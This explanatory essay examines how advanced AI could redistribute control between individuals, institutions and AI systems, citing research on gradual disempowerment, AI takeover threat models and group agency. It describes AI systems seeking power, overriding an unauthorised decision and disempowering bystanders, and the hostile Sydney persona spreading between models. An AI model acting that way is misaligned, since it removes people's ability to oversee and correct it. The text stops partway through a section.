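# How advanced AI could redistribute control and autonomy between individuals and collective bodies

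## What does it mean to have control, or to be autonomous?

Advanced AI could change who makes the decisions that shape people's lives. Individuals and collective bodies now make most of those decisions. Collective bodies are organised groups, such as states, firms and associations, that make decisions in their own name. In future, a small group of people or AI systems themselves could make more of the decisions. Researchers ask who would gain control, who would lose it and how. These questions are pressing in late 2026 because courts, companies and armies already let AI systems do part of their decision-making. Yet *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the debate about "losing control" of AI lacks a clear definition of control.

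Much of this research concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across nearly all cognitive work. Post-AGI scenarios describe how society might look once AGI is in wide use. In some, individuals live more freely than almost anyone does today, while in others a state, a company or a machine decides nearly everything. These scenarios are hard to compare when one author uses "control" to mean the power to switch a machine off and another uses it to mean a say in how one's own life goes.

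### Control as setting and reaching goals

Writers on AI risk mostly use "loss of control" to mean a failure to restrain an AI system. Chin and colleagues start instead from what people want to do, and define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and then to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does, and a lottery winner was not in control, because the win was due to chance. Power over one's surroundings is not enough either, since a farmer with a good harvest who cannot cook will stay hungry. So people could keep control of what they care about without commanding every AI system, and they could also lose control without anyone or anything else gaining it. For example, courts lose some control over their cases when they must sift through floods of AI-generated fake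 evidence.

Suppose a growing town needs more water, and its council uses an AI system to decide whether to build a reservoir, where, and how large. Under this definition, the council needs four things to be in control of the town's water supply.

A council in control of its water supply must be able to set goals and change them. If a survey rules out the valley it chose for a reservoir, it has to be able to find another site, or give up on the reservoir and buy water from a neighbouring county. A council that cannot abandon a failed plan has lost some control, even if its pumps run perfectly. Its goals form a hierarchy, with ideals at the top (a town people can afford to live in), then strategic goals (a secure supply for thirty years), then tactical and operational goals (which valley, which contractor).

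Control requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. In managing a river, for example, gauges and meters supply readings, a person or system chooses a response, and crews or valves carry it out. The gauges then measure its effect, and the cycle repeats. The loop fails if a gauge is wrong, if the decision-maker has a poor model of the river, or if nobody acts on the order. AI can be used at any of these steps.

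It also needs enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs its plans. This idea comes from the law of requisite variety (1956), in which the cybernetician Ross Ashby argued that a system can cope only with the range of disturbances it has responses for. A heater lacks this capacity if it is too weak for a blizzard, or if it is powerful but reads the temperature only once a year. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. For example, a full reservoir doesn't help in a drought if the operating rules forbid anyone to release the water.

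Last, the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole. Two goals are aligned when pursuing one helps to achieve the other, misaligned when it puts the other at risk, and irrelevant to each other when it does neither. The engineer's goal of learning the guitar is irrelevant to the council's goals, but the AI system's goal of minimising the cost per litre is misaligned with them if the councillors also wanted to spare a village. Tighter instructions would help, but they also narrow the range of responses open to the system, so there is often a trade-off between alignment and capacity.

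Chin and colleagues define control using a function, *f*(*g*, *s*), which takes a goal *g* and a system *s* for pursuing it and returns "yes" when the goal is plausible and the system has a high chance of reaching it. Someone is in control of a goal *g* if they have a system *s* available for which *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes. Control of one goal therefore does not guarantee control of another, even where one is a step towards the other. And because a council and a shopkeeper have different systems available to them, the council may control a goal that the shopkeeper does not. The statement that "humans have lost control" is therefore incomplete, because it does not say which humans or at what level. A shepherd with a good dog controls the flock without steering each sheep. Similarly, delegation, which means giving another person or system the authority to decide or act on one's behalf, can cause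 a council to lose control of pipe pressures while strengthening its control of the water supply.

### The reservoir at three scales

The first example is a resident whose orchard lies in the valley that the AI system recommends. In the past, this resident could read the engineer's report, find a mistake in it, speak at the public meeting and win over a few councillors. Now the councillors have a ranking of sites that none of them can fully explain, and a machine-written summary in which the resident's objection takes up one line. The resident can still see what is happening and form a judgement, but can no longer do anything that makes a difference, so the loop has broken at intervention. The resident's other goal, having tap water in August, is more secure than before. AI could also work in the resident's favour, because an assistant that can digest six hundred pages of hydrology in a minute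 gives a private person a capacity that only the council's consultants used to have.

AI increases the council's capacity by letting it compare thousands of designs instead of three. But the council risks losing control of its highest-level goals. Whether it has goals of its own, beyond those of its members, is a separate problem about group agents. Chin and colleagues observe that AI planning tools tend to optimise short-term quantities that are easy to measure, such as cost, and that an organisation which adopts the goals they recommend can drift away from its values even though no single decision looks wrong. They advise groups to let AI set operational goals under human checks, but to keep it in an advisory role for strategic ones. Strategic choices are rare, so there is little data to train on, and mistakes in them take years to show. A dam is among the most strategic choices a town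 council makes, so under this advice AI's role in that decision would be advisory.

One reservoir hardly matters to humanity, but thousands of towns consulting the same few models might. Humanity has no central authority and no designed control loop, and much of its resilience has come from different places making different mistakes. By late 2025, according to an estimate cited by Chin and colleagues, three companies held 88% of the market for connecting business software to large language models. If those companies' models share a blind spot about drought, towns on several continents will build reservoirs that are too small in the same decade. Each town may have had good local reasons to delegate. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how such steps could add up to a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states.

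In the reservoir case, the same system that takes control from the orchard's owner can give it to the council. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) reports simulations in which an AI assistant helps one user in a small grid world that a bystander also occupies. Across conditions, the bystander lost power in between 27% and 96% of the generated settings. Among assistants that could intervene directly, those that inferred and pursued the user's goal produced the high figure, and those that tried to widen the user's range of possible actions produced the low one. More capable assistants did not always leave the bystander worse off. The percentages don't predict what would happen in a real town, which has courts, votes and neighbours who can object, but the simulations show that an assistant can harm a third party simply by serving its user. The total amount of control can also change,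 since a failure at one large AI provider could take control from both the council and the orchard's owner at once.

### Three accounts of individual autonomy

Individual autonomy is a person's capacity to direct their life by their own values and judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025) distinguishes it from freedom, which concerns the ability to act on one's desires. Autonomy concerns whether those desires are one's own. The orchard's owner can lose the fight over the valley without becoming less autonomous. A neighbour who supports the dam after months of messages tailored to their fears has got what they wanted, but may be less autonomous than the owner. Philosophers disagree about what makes a desire, or a life, one's own.

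Some accounts define autonomy by how a person relates to their own desires. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as the desire for a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. When they take the drug, they act on a will they do not want to have. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but later philosophers used the idea as a model of autonomy. Gerald Dworkin, in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), required that a person's reflection on their desires be free of manipulation and coercion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Dworkin had at first also required that people identify with their desires, but he replaced that condition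 with the capacity to ask whether they do. Reath (1998) explains in *Autonomy, ethical* that on accounts of this type, any values are compatible with autonomy, provided that the person accepts them on their own.

The standard objection is a regress. Someone who can implant a desire in a person can presumably implant approval of it too, so checking that approval requires a third level of reflection, then a fourth. Frankfurt first answered by appealing to a person's decisive commitments. Later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he appealed to satisfaction, an absence of restlessness or resistance towards one's own motives. That seems a weak defence against a skilled persuader, who would aim to produce that satisfaction. Other philosophers therefore ask how a person came to hold their values.

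Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that autonomy depends on a person's circumstances as well as their mind. An autonomous person is part author of their own life, which requires suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Raz imagined a man who falls into a pit and spends the rest of his life there, with enough food and no pain, choosing only whether to eat or sleep now or a little later. He also imagined a woman on an island who is constantly hunted by a fierce animal and can think only about staying alive. Neither has an autonomous life, however firmly they endorse their desires, because he has only trivial choices and all of hers affect her survival. The variety of options matters more than their number, so a hundred identical houses offer less choice than a flat in town and a house in the suburbs.

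Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) is strictly a theory of freedom, but it bears directly on who directs a person's life. For Pettit, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in certain choices the other could make, whether or not it ever does. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the interfering party to follow the interests of the people affected, as they themselves judge them. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, recalls Pettit's example of a horse that is not free even when its rider lets it wander where it likes, because the rider can pick up the reins at any moment. Laws also interfere with people, but they need not dominate citizens who can effectively contest them.

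Suppose an AI system runs the economy, provides housing, medicine and company on request, and interferes with nobody, but is so powerful that nobody could stop it if it began to interfere. On Frankfurt and Dworkin's view, people under this system can be fully autonomous, because its power doesn't affect whether they endorse their desires or whether they came to endorse them without manipulation. They would not be fully autonomous if the system had nudged their tastes towards whatever it could most easily supply, and they might not notice that it had.

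By Raz's conditions, whether people are autonomous under an AI system that provides for them depends on what is left for them to do. Someone who now works two jobs to pay the rent is somewhat like the hunted woman, and would gain autonomy. But some options exist only because people need one another's work, such as supporting a family, running a clinic or deciding where a reservoir should go. If the system does all of this better and leaves people only amusements, their position comes to resemble that of the man in the pit, though in much greater comfort. By Pettit's standard they are unfree from the first day, however well the system treats them, unless they have an effective way to contest and halt its decisions. Conversely, a town whose residents can overrule their AI system but have only two or three ways of life to choose from passes Pettit's test and fails Raz's.

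Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, but denies that this makes it bad to have. In one of Luck's thought experiments, a decadent future humanity decides to strike first at any alien civilisation that has a superintelligent AI or is close to having one, and humanity's own AI system prevents the attack. Luck judges this future better than one in which the system could not intervene, and concludes that people should want optimal rather than maximal freedom, leaving room for interference that is right. This argument is about how much freedom is worth, and it does not contradict Pettit's description of the case. It also requires an AI system that can correctly identify when interference is right, and Luck is not especially confident that a real one would do so.

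### Welfare, legitimacy and disempowerment

Welfare is how well a person's life goes, and legitimacy is the right to decide for others, as distinct from the ability to do so or the quality of the decisions. Both can part company with control and autonomy. If the council votes fairly for the dam and pays the orchard's owner generously, the owner loses control of the land, keeps their autonomy, may end up better off, and has lost to a legitimate decision. If an AI system that nobody authorised overrides the council and picks a different valley, the owner gets exactly what they wanted from a decision-maker with no right to decide. (Whether deciding better could itself create such a right is a dispute about legitimate authority.)

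Acting for someone's welfare can still reduce their autonomy. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, holds that an AI risks disempowering users when it substitutes its own value judgements for theirs, even if its purpose is benign. The study measures outcomes rather than capacities. Suppose the orchard's owner is short of time and has an AI write the letter of objection, and the letter argues from values the owner does not share. The owner is disempowered on that occasion, even though their ability to judge is undamaged.

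In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three things "disempowerment" could mean when AI systems seize power: domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. He first defines power-over as the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not, and power-to as the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions. Domination is illegitimate power-over. A basketball coach has power over a team but disempowers nobody, because the team consents to it. Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build a flourishing life, for instance to get food and shelter or to form relationships. Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence, as a species, over the decisions that shape civilisation.

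Bales points out that a quick argument for pessimism fails because it mixes these senses of power. The argument is that AI systems will seek power, because money, energy and computing help with almost any goal, and that humans will lose because whatever power one party gains, another must lose. The first premise concerns power-to, which one party can gain while everyone benefits, as when a researcher grows rich by curing cancer, whereas the second fits domination, which always has a victim. AI systems could still harm people by using their new capacities to rule over them or by taking resources they need. Bales thinks the worst outcomes are most plausible if some systems pursue vast goals over long periods, but finds the existing arguments that this will happen speculative.

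The three kinds of disempowerment can occur separately. The all-providing AI system dominates people in Pettit's sense, and also disenfranchises them if it decides where civilisation goes, but it need not incapacitate anyone. Bales describes a future in which humans keep the Earth and flourish there, but are disenfranchised because AI systems run the rest of the galaxy. Disenfranchisement applies to humanity as a whole, which limits its use for questions about who gains control. If one dictator rules through obedient machines, humanity is not disenfranchised, even though everyone except the dictator has lost their say. Bales's notion of domination does not cover this case either if it refers only to AI systems' power over humans, but Pettit's does, because a person can also dominate others.

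## Can a state or a firm have control of its own?

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organised groups are agents in their own right, with judgements that can differ from those of their members. They reject the view that statements about what a council wants or a firm intends are just shorthand for what the councillors or managers want. On that view, collective bodies have no control beyond what their members exercise together. If List and Pettit are right, AI could give an organisation more control without giving more to any of the people in it.

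### How a board can disagree with its directors

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) says that an agent must have states that work as beliefs, states that work as goals, and a capacity to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals in line with those beliefs. Meeting these conditions requires organisation but not a brain. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, describes strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They act together, but nothing settles what they would do as a group if the child were on a crumbling cliff instead. A company has procedures that settle such questions, and it keeps them when its staff change. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) summarises Peter French's argument that a corporation's organisation chart and decision rules turn the intentions of individuals into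 a corporate decision.

Voting is a common procedure of this kind, and it can go wrong in a way that List and Pettit call the discursive dilemma. Suppose three directors of a ferry company are considering a new night service and agree to launch it if and only if it is both safe and affordable.

| | Is it safe? | Is it affordable? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brown | Yes | No | No |
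| Clark | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Although each director's views are consistent, the board's majority views are not. The board holds, each time by two votes to one, that the ferry service is safe, that it is affordable, and that it should not go ahead. If the board votes on the two premises and lets the conclusion follow, it approves the service even though Brown and Clark oppose it. If it votes only on the conclusion, it rejects the service but cannot give a reason that a majority of its directors accepts.

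Suppose the service must also be legal, and that Adams now thinks it is unsafe, Brown thinks it is unaffordable and Clark thinks it is illegal. Each premise still passes by two votes to one, so a board that votes on premises will launch a service that every director opposes.

Other procedures share this problem with majority voting. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent judgements on connected issues like the ones before the ferry board if it accepts any combination of consistent views, gives all members equal weight, and settles every issue by applying the same rule to the members' views on that issue alone. To stay consistent, a group must sometimes let its answer to one question depend on its answers to others. The members' views taken together can still determine the group's views, but the group's view on an issue need not match theirs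 on that issue.

Pettit's simplest remedy is a straw vote. The board votes on each question in turn and checks the result against its earlier votes. If the votes conflict, the board discusses which one to give up. Giving up "safe" or "affordable" cancels the night service, while giving up "don't launch" sends the ferry out. The votes do not determine which one to give up, so the board has to make up its mind. Pettit therefore says that such a group has a mind of its own, as *Groups with Minds of their Own* had already argued from the same dilemma.

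List also argues from social science. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational agents, and scholars of international relations do the same with states. If nobody can explain a body's behaviour without treating it as an agent, that is a provisional reason to believe it is one. An assumption's usefulness in a model is fairly weak evidence by itself, because a better model might not need it. The ferry board example is more persuasive, because anyone who considered only what each director wanted would predict the wrong decision.

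### States and firms as older artificial agents

List also treats group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence that runs on "social" rather than electronic hardware. People and procedures do the work that chips and code do in a computer. Kuipers (2012), in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, had made a similar case for corporations, arguing that they meet a standard textbook definition of an intelligent agent because they solve problems and decide how best to reach their goals.

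The political theorist David Runciman argues in *The Handover* (2023) that people began building artificial agents a few hundred years ago, in the form of states and corporations, and gave them control over much of life. These bodies can do far more than any individual and can last indefinitely. They have made people richer, safer and healthier, but may yet destroy humanity. In *Cyborgs Old & New*, a review of the book, Smith traces the idea to Thomas Hobbes, who saw the state as this kind of artificial intelligence. Later theorists described how bureaucratic routine limits the spontaneity of the people who work within it, so that an office makes decisions in a way no individual would.

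Runciman concludes that humanity will not face AI as a single party, because people already depend on states and corporations, which have purposes and powers of their own. He also sees these bodies as the best means of restraining AI, although they now use it in ways that undermine people's freedom. A handover of control to AI would therefore not be the first, and people have some experience of living with powerful artificial agents. How reassuring this is depends on how similar a government department is to an AI system.

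### Does it matter that people still fill the seats?

An obvious objection is that states and firms are made of people, and every order passes through someone who understands it and could refuse. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's theory with an account, based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work, in which individuals synchronise their intentions. Pettit concedes that a human group acts only if its members knowingly play their parts, whereas an ant colony acts as one agent because its members follow more or less mechanical programmes. He concludes that the members of a human group "remain ultimately in charge".

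The ferry board is a test case for that claim. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes that an agent controls an action when its own beliefs and goals make the difference to whether the action happens. When the board votes only on premises, the ferry will sail even if Brown and Clark become strongly opposed to the launch, but it will not sail if the board's answer on safety changes. The board's judgements therefore explain the launch better than the directors' opinions about launching do. The directors could still change the voting rule together, so they are in charge as a body, but this gives Brown little control when the other two are happy with the rule.

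People can also take part knowingly without taking part freely. In Pettit's own example, workers join a company because the alternative is starvation. They know what they are contributing to but can hardly refuse.

An organization can have every position filled and still have nobody in control of what matters. In 1987 the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a passenger ferry, sank in the English Channel, and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but List recounts that the courts found no individual responsible to a degree that matched the harm. List calls such a shortfall a responsibility gap, and argues that holding the company itself responsible could have closed it.

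The objection therefore does not show that groups lack judgements of their own, but it does identify a safeguard. A person within the group can notice that the rules have produced an absurd result and object, stall or resign. AI could remove that safeguard. List points out that a group agent is made up of humans, whereas humans merely design and start an AI system, which may then need little or no human input. Runciman's comparison is weakest here, because past states and corporations could not run without people.

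### What changes when AI takes the seats

Suppose the ferry company first has an AI system write its safety and cost reports, and later has it check the directors' votes for consistency. Pettit notes that a group may let a committee repair its inconsistent votes, and even dictate the repair. An AI system in that role would decide whether the ferry sails every time the directors split as they did above, even though the checking looks like clerical work. The company would stop contradicting itself, but its members would decide less, even though the directors would still vote.

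The company might also become much better at its job. A system that reads every maintenance log could catch the kind of sloppiness that sank the *Herald*. If copies of one model replaced all three directors, the discursive dilemma would rarely arise, because copies that see the same evidence tend to give the same answers.

That coherence makes mistakes harder to discover, because disagreement between directors is one way a board finds them. A board of AI agents might also behave in ways that its members do not when alone. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) cites experiments in which agents assigned different political positions drifted towards the model's own leanings as they debated. It also cites experiments in which populations of interacting agents developed collective biases that none of them showed alone. Testing each agent separately would not reveal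 such a bias, just as interviewing the ferry directors separately would not reveal what their board will do.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is a small example of how a firm can lose some control through its own AI delegates. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in the first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. It had met an operational goal, cheaper chats, but undermined a strategic one, service that customers value. Managers had chosen the measure of success, so the assistant did not seize control. Klarna kept control at the higher level because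 it noticed the problem and could still hire people to fix it.

Air Canada lost control of what it promised when its website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was booking flights after a grandmother's death, that passengers could claim the airline's bereavement discount after travelling. Another page on the site ruled this out, and the airline refused to pay. It argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal observed that this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, rejected the argument and awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

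Pettit's theory helps to explain why the excuse was a poor one. A group displays only the attitudes that its authorised spokesperson gives it, so it cannot claim that the spokesperson was wrong about what it thinks. Air Canada had authorised two sources to speak for it, and they contradicted each other. It had to pay for what its chatbot said, which no human had written.

### Who gives an organisation of AI agents its orders?

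In an office staffed by people, power is partly informal. An experienced secretary can delay a bad order, and staff may ignore a manager with a grand title. Shariff (2026) argues in *The Authority Resolution Framework* that AI agents move this informal power to whoever controls the agents' objectives (what they try to achieve) and permissions (what the software lets them do).

Shariff gives the example of a treasurer who pays a company's invoices but needs a department head's consent above $500. A human treasurer might still question a suspicious invoice for $480, but an AI treasurer that checks only the limit would pay it. And if an engineer sets the limit in the software at $5,000, the department head loses a power they still have under the company's rules. In Shariff's view, companies have always had gaps between authority on paper and authority in practice, and human judgement made up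 for them. Shariff proposes measuring the gap with a score that business, technical and governance staff would each have to approve, but has not yet tested it in a real company.

People can also influence an AI system by controlling its data. Someone who chooses which reports reach the ferry company's system can largely determine its answer to "Is it safe?" without changing its objectives or permissions. That person may be a junior employee or an outside supplier, and the directors may not know that the choice exists.

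The same people are responsible on List's account. Humans can be responsible for what a group or an AI system does because they carried out the action, authorised it or designed the system that produced it. As AI agents carry out more of the actions, responsibility falls increasingly on the people who authorise the actions and design the systems. List would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they, or their legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible. Where that is unrealistic, strict liability could make owners or operators pay for any harm, whether or not they were at fault.

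Making responsibility clear can concentrate control. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) cites a theorem by Braham and van Hees (2018) about decisions like the ferry vote. Under the theorem, a procedure that leaves no responsibility gap and does not fragment responsibility among the members must be a dictatorship, in which one member determines the outcome. If a company put a single executive in command of all its AI agents so that someone was always answerable, it would take away the say that the other directors had.

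### Is AI a fourth actor or an instrument?

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that some AI systems are no longer just something firms and states use, and that policymakers should treat them as a fourth actor in society, alongside People, the State and Enterprises. Each of the four can hold five kinds of power. Economic power allocates resources, epistemic power controls information and what counts as fact, and narrative power shapes how people interpret those facts. Authoritative power rests on accepted legitimacy, and physical power rests on force or control of movement.

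| Kind of power | People | State | Enterprises | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Work and spending | Taxes and market rules | Capital, prices and jobs | Automated purchasing and allocation |
| Epistemic | Expertise and open knowledge | Official statistics and research funding | Private data and research | Models that classify and infer |
| Narrative | Culture and social movements | Education and public communication | Marketing and platform design | Ranking of content and synthetic media |
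| Authoritative | Votes and juries | Courts and sovereignty | Contracts and management | Decisions that others delegate to it |
| Physical | Protest and self-defence | Army and police | Infrastructure and logistics | Robots and control of machinery |

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues call something an actor when others must arrange their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and cannot easily bypass or override it. A fraud-detection system that freezes bank accounts can qualify, but a market does not, because it has no boundaries or outputs of its own and results from what many actors do. The test sets aside consciousness and moral status, just as a company does not need feelings to be a legal person.

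In this model, AI's power is currently greatest over information and interpretation. A government can base its legitimacy on elections and a firm on its contracts, but an AI system has only the authority people give it by relying on it. In 2020, the British government used an algorithm to grade students whose exams it had cancelled, then dropped the algorithm after a public outcry. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues take this as evidence that such authority can collapse suddenly.

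It also supports the opposing view, that AI is an instrument. A government that can discard an algorithm and return to teachers' assessments can still override the algorithm. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the bank's fraud detector is a system for pursuing the bank's goals, because the bank decides what it should look for. The detector can pass Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues' test without setting any goals.

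The choice of description has legal consequences. In 2017 a report for the European Parliament recommended exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which could then be liable for damage. The roboticist Noel Sharkey objected that manufacturers were trying to escape responsibility for their machines. List replies that legal personality for an AI system need not excuse its makers, just as a company's legal personality does not excuse its directors. Still, Air Canada's defence shows that a company can be tempted to present an instrument as an actor once something has gone wrong.

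For most present systems, whether AI counts as a fourth actor seems to depend on a person's relationship to the system. A customer with a frozen account can neither inspect nor overrule the fraud detector, and has to deal with it much as with an official. But the bank can retrain it or switch it off. A separate column for AI reflects the customer's experience, but it can hide that an enterprise often holds the power listed there. The case for AI as a fourth actor becomes harder to dismiss when a system is so embedded in an institution's work that even its owner cannot remove it without serious disruption, or when it begins to set goals of its own.

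### Is a group's autonomy worth anything in itself?

If the ferry company ended up with no human directors, staff or shareholders but went on choosing goals and reaching them, it would be in control in Chin and colleagues' sense. List would deny that this control has any value in itself. In List's view, groups and present AI systems should have only derivative rights, which are justified by the interests of beings who matter in their own right. A university, for example, may own buildings and hire staff because this helps it educate people. List holds that a being must have at least the potential for conscious experience to matter in its own right, and current neuroscience gives no reason to think that corporations have it. Theories of consciousness remain in dispute, and List notes that Silver (2018) argues for giving corporations a certain moral status.

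Nations are a harder case than ferry companies. If a foreign power's AI system governed a small country with the laws and services its citizens would have chosen, and left their private lives alone, many people would say that the country had lost something. List could answer that the citizens had lost it, because each of them used to have a share in governing. But if they had stopped voting long ago and did not miss it, then either nothing of value was lost, or the loss falls on later generations who might have wanted that share, or a country's autonomy has a value that its members' interests do not explain.

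## Would states and markets still serve people they no longer need?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens almost everywhere could slowly lose their share in governing their countries if economies, cultures and states come to run on AI instead of on people. They call this gradual disempowerment. It could happen without a foreign power taking control, an AI system seeking power, or anyone planning it.

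### Why institutions serve people at all

Markets and governments give people much of what they want, but nothing in their nature guarantees it. Kulveit and colleagues call institutions aligned to the extent that they do this, and describe two ways people keep them aligned. Explicit alignment comes from deliberate acts, such as voting, striking, boycotting a company or choosing what to buy. Implicit alignment comes from institutions' dependence on people. A company without workers produces nothing, and a government whose police refuse to fire on a crowd cannot put down a protest, so both must keep people alive, fairly healthy and willing enough to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than votes, though people overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it.

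AI could weaken both kinds of alignment. If AI systems do most of the work and the thinking, institutions no longer need to keep people productive or content. Deliberate acts also lose force. A strike doesn't threaten an employer who can run the plant with AI, and a boycott needs customers with money to withhold. Where institutions already reward something harmful, such as making a product addictive, AI would help companies pursue that reward more effectively.

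This argument assumes that AI replaces people rather than helping them. Calculators took over arithmetic, but people still decided what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it can increasingly do both. The argument would be much weaker if there were still many tasks that AI did badly or that customers insisted on having a person do.

### Economy, culture and state

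In the United States, workers receive about 60% of the income counted in gross domestic product (GDP), a share that has stayed steady for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of the spending. So people do most of the work and buy most of what it produces. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want wages, and because the buyer earns a wage too. If AI does the work, the money goes to whoever controls the AI. Producers then have less reason to make what ordinary people want, and more reason to build data centres and power stations.

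Companies would find it hard to avoid replacing people with AI. A firm that requires a person to approve every decision will be slower than its rivals. Training a human expert takes years, whereas copying an AI system takes only computing power. Human workers also come with minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, few of which apply to AI. If students expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, which gives employers another reason to automate.

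In a scenario that Kulveit and colleagues base on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would not be evidence that workers were safe. Korinek and Suh also model a case in which wages fall sharply and later recover, because some tasks still cannot be automated.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today but control a shrinking share of resources and decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI companies outbid households for land and energy. Entertainment could be almost free in such an economy while food and housing were unaffordable.

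Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a set of variants, such as beliefs, customs and works of art, that compete to spread. Until now these have needed people to pass them on, so a creed that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, select and pass on much of culture, a harmful idea could spread without healthy human communities to carry it.

One small precedent is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and this text became training data for later models. Models from other companies then behaved similarly after a few lines of prompting. This shows that a pattern of behaviour can pass from one AI system to another through public text, though people did much to spread it because they found Sydney fascinating.

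Relative disempowerment in culture might even feel like a golden age. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, even though their cultures remain marginal in the states around them.

States depend on their citizens for taxes, soldiers, officials and everyday compliance with the law. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that this dependence helped make states more responsive. Governments that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police who obey orders. AI could supply the revenue, surveillance and weapons instead. It could also draft and interpret laws too complicated for anyone to use without AI. Elections might continue, but politicians would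 ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing ones mean.

One institution can correct another, as when a state regulates a market, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can do harm as easily as good. For decades, tobacco companies used their money to shape laws and public attitudes. A remedy can also move the problem from one institution to another. If the state pays an income to people who have lost their jobs, they depend on a state that no longer needs them. If it protects them from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they can see and hear. Giving citizens more direct power over the state would not solve the problem either, because whoever shaped the culture could then steer policy by influencing them.

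### A state that lives on AI profits

Suppose a country produces $1,000 billion of goods and services a year and pays out 60% of that as wages. It taxes wages at 30% and profits at 10%. AI then doubles production, but the share paid as wages falls to 10%.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total production | $1,000bn | $2,000bn |
| Wages | $600bn | $200bn |
| Profits | $400bn | $1,800bn |
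| Tax on wages (30%) | $180bn | $60bn |
| Tax on profits (10%) | $40bn | $180bn |
| Total revenue | $220bn | $240bn |
| Share of revenue from wages | 82% | 25% |

The government is slightly richer, but it depends much less on taxes from workers. Before AI, if workers had withheld a fifth of wage taxes in protest, the government would have lost $36 billion, or 16% of its revenue. Now it would lose $12 billion, or 5%. It also has less reason to invest in workers. Suppose a training programme costs $8 billion a year and raises wages by 5%. Before AI, it would have added $30 billion to wages and $9 billion to tax revenue, which more than covers its cost. Now it would add $10 billion to wages and $3 billion to revenue, so the government would lose $5 billion a year.

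Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the "intelligence curse" (*The Intelligence Curse*, 2025). They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten the organisations' power through votes or revolt. Human-level AI would remove the financial reason. Governments would have little financial reason to fund schools, for example, though parents might still want human teachers. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5% of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. In the example, taxes on profits end up supplying 75%, the same share as oil in Saudi Arabia.

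But a government can do things that bring in no money. This one has $20 billion more than before, enough to run the training programme twice over, and its citizens can still vote to fund it. If they also voted to raise the tax on profits to 20%, revenue would reach $420 billion, almost double the original figure, and only 14% of it would come from wages. As a state gets better at collecting AI wealth for its citizens, it depends less on their work.

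The bargaining power that workers lose does not simply disappear. Much of it passes to the owners of the AI companies, who now supply most of the revenue and may be able to move their profits abroad. (Whether a few owners could use this position to seize power deliberately is a separate question.)

### Did oil make governments less accountable?

The closest historical test is rentier states, which live mainly on income from a natural resource such as oil rather than on taxes from their citizens. In theory, rulers who tax their people little face fewer demands to account for how they use the money. They can also spend oil income on buying support or on security forces.

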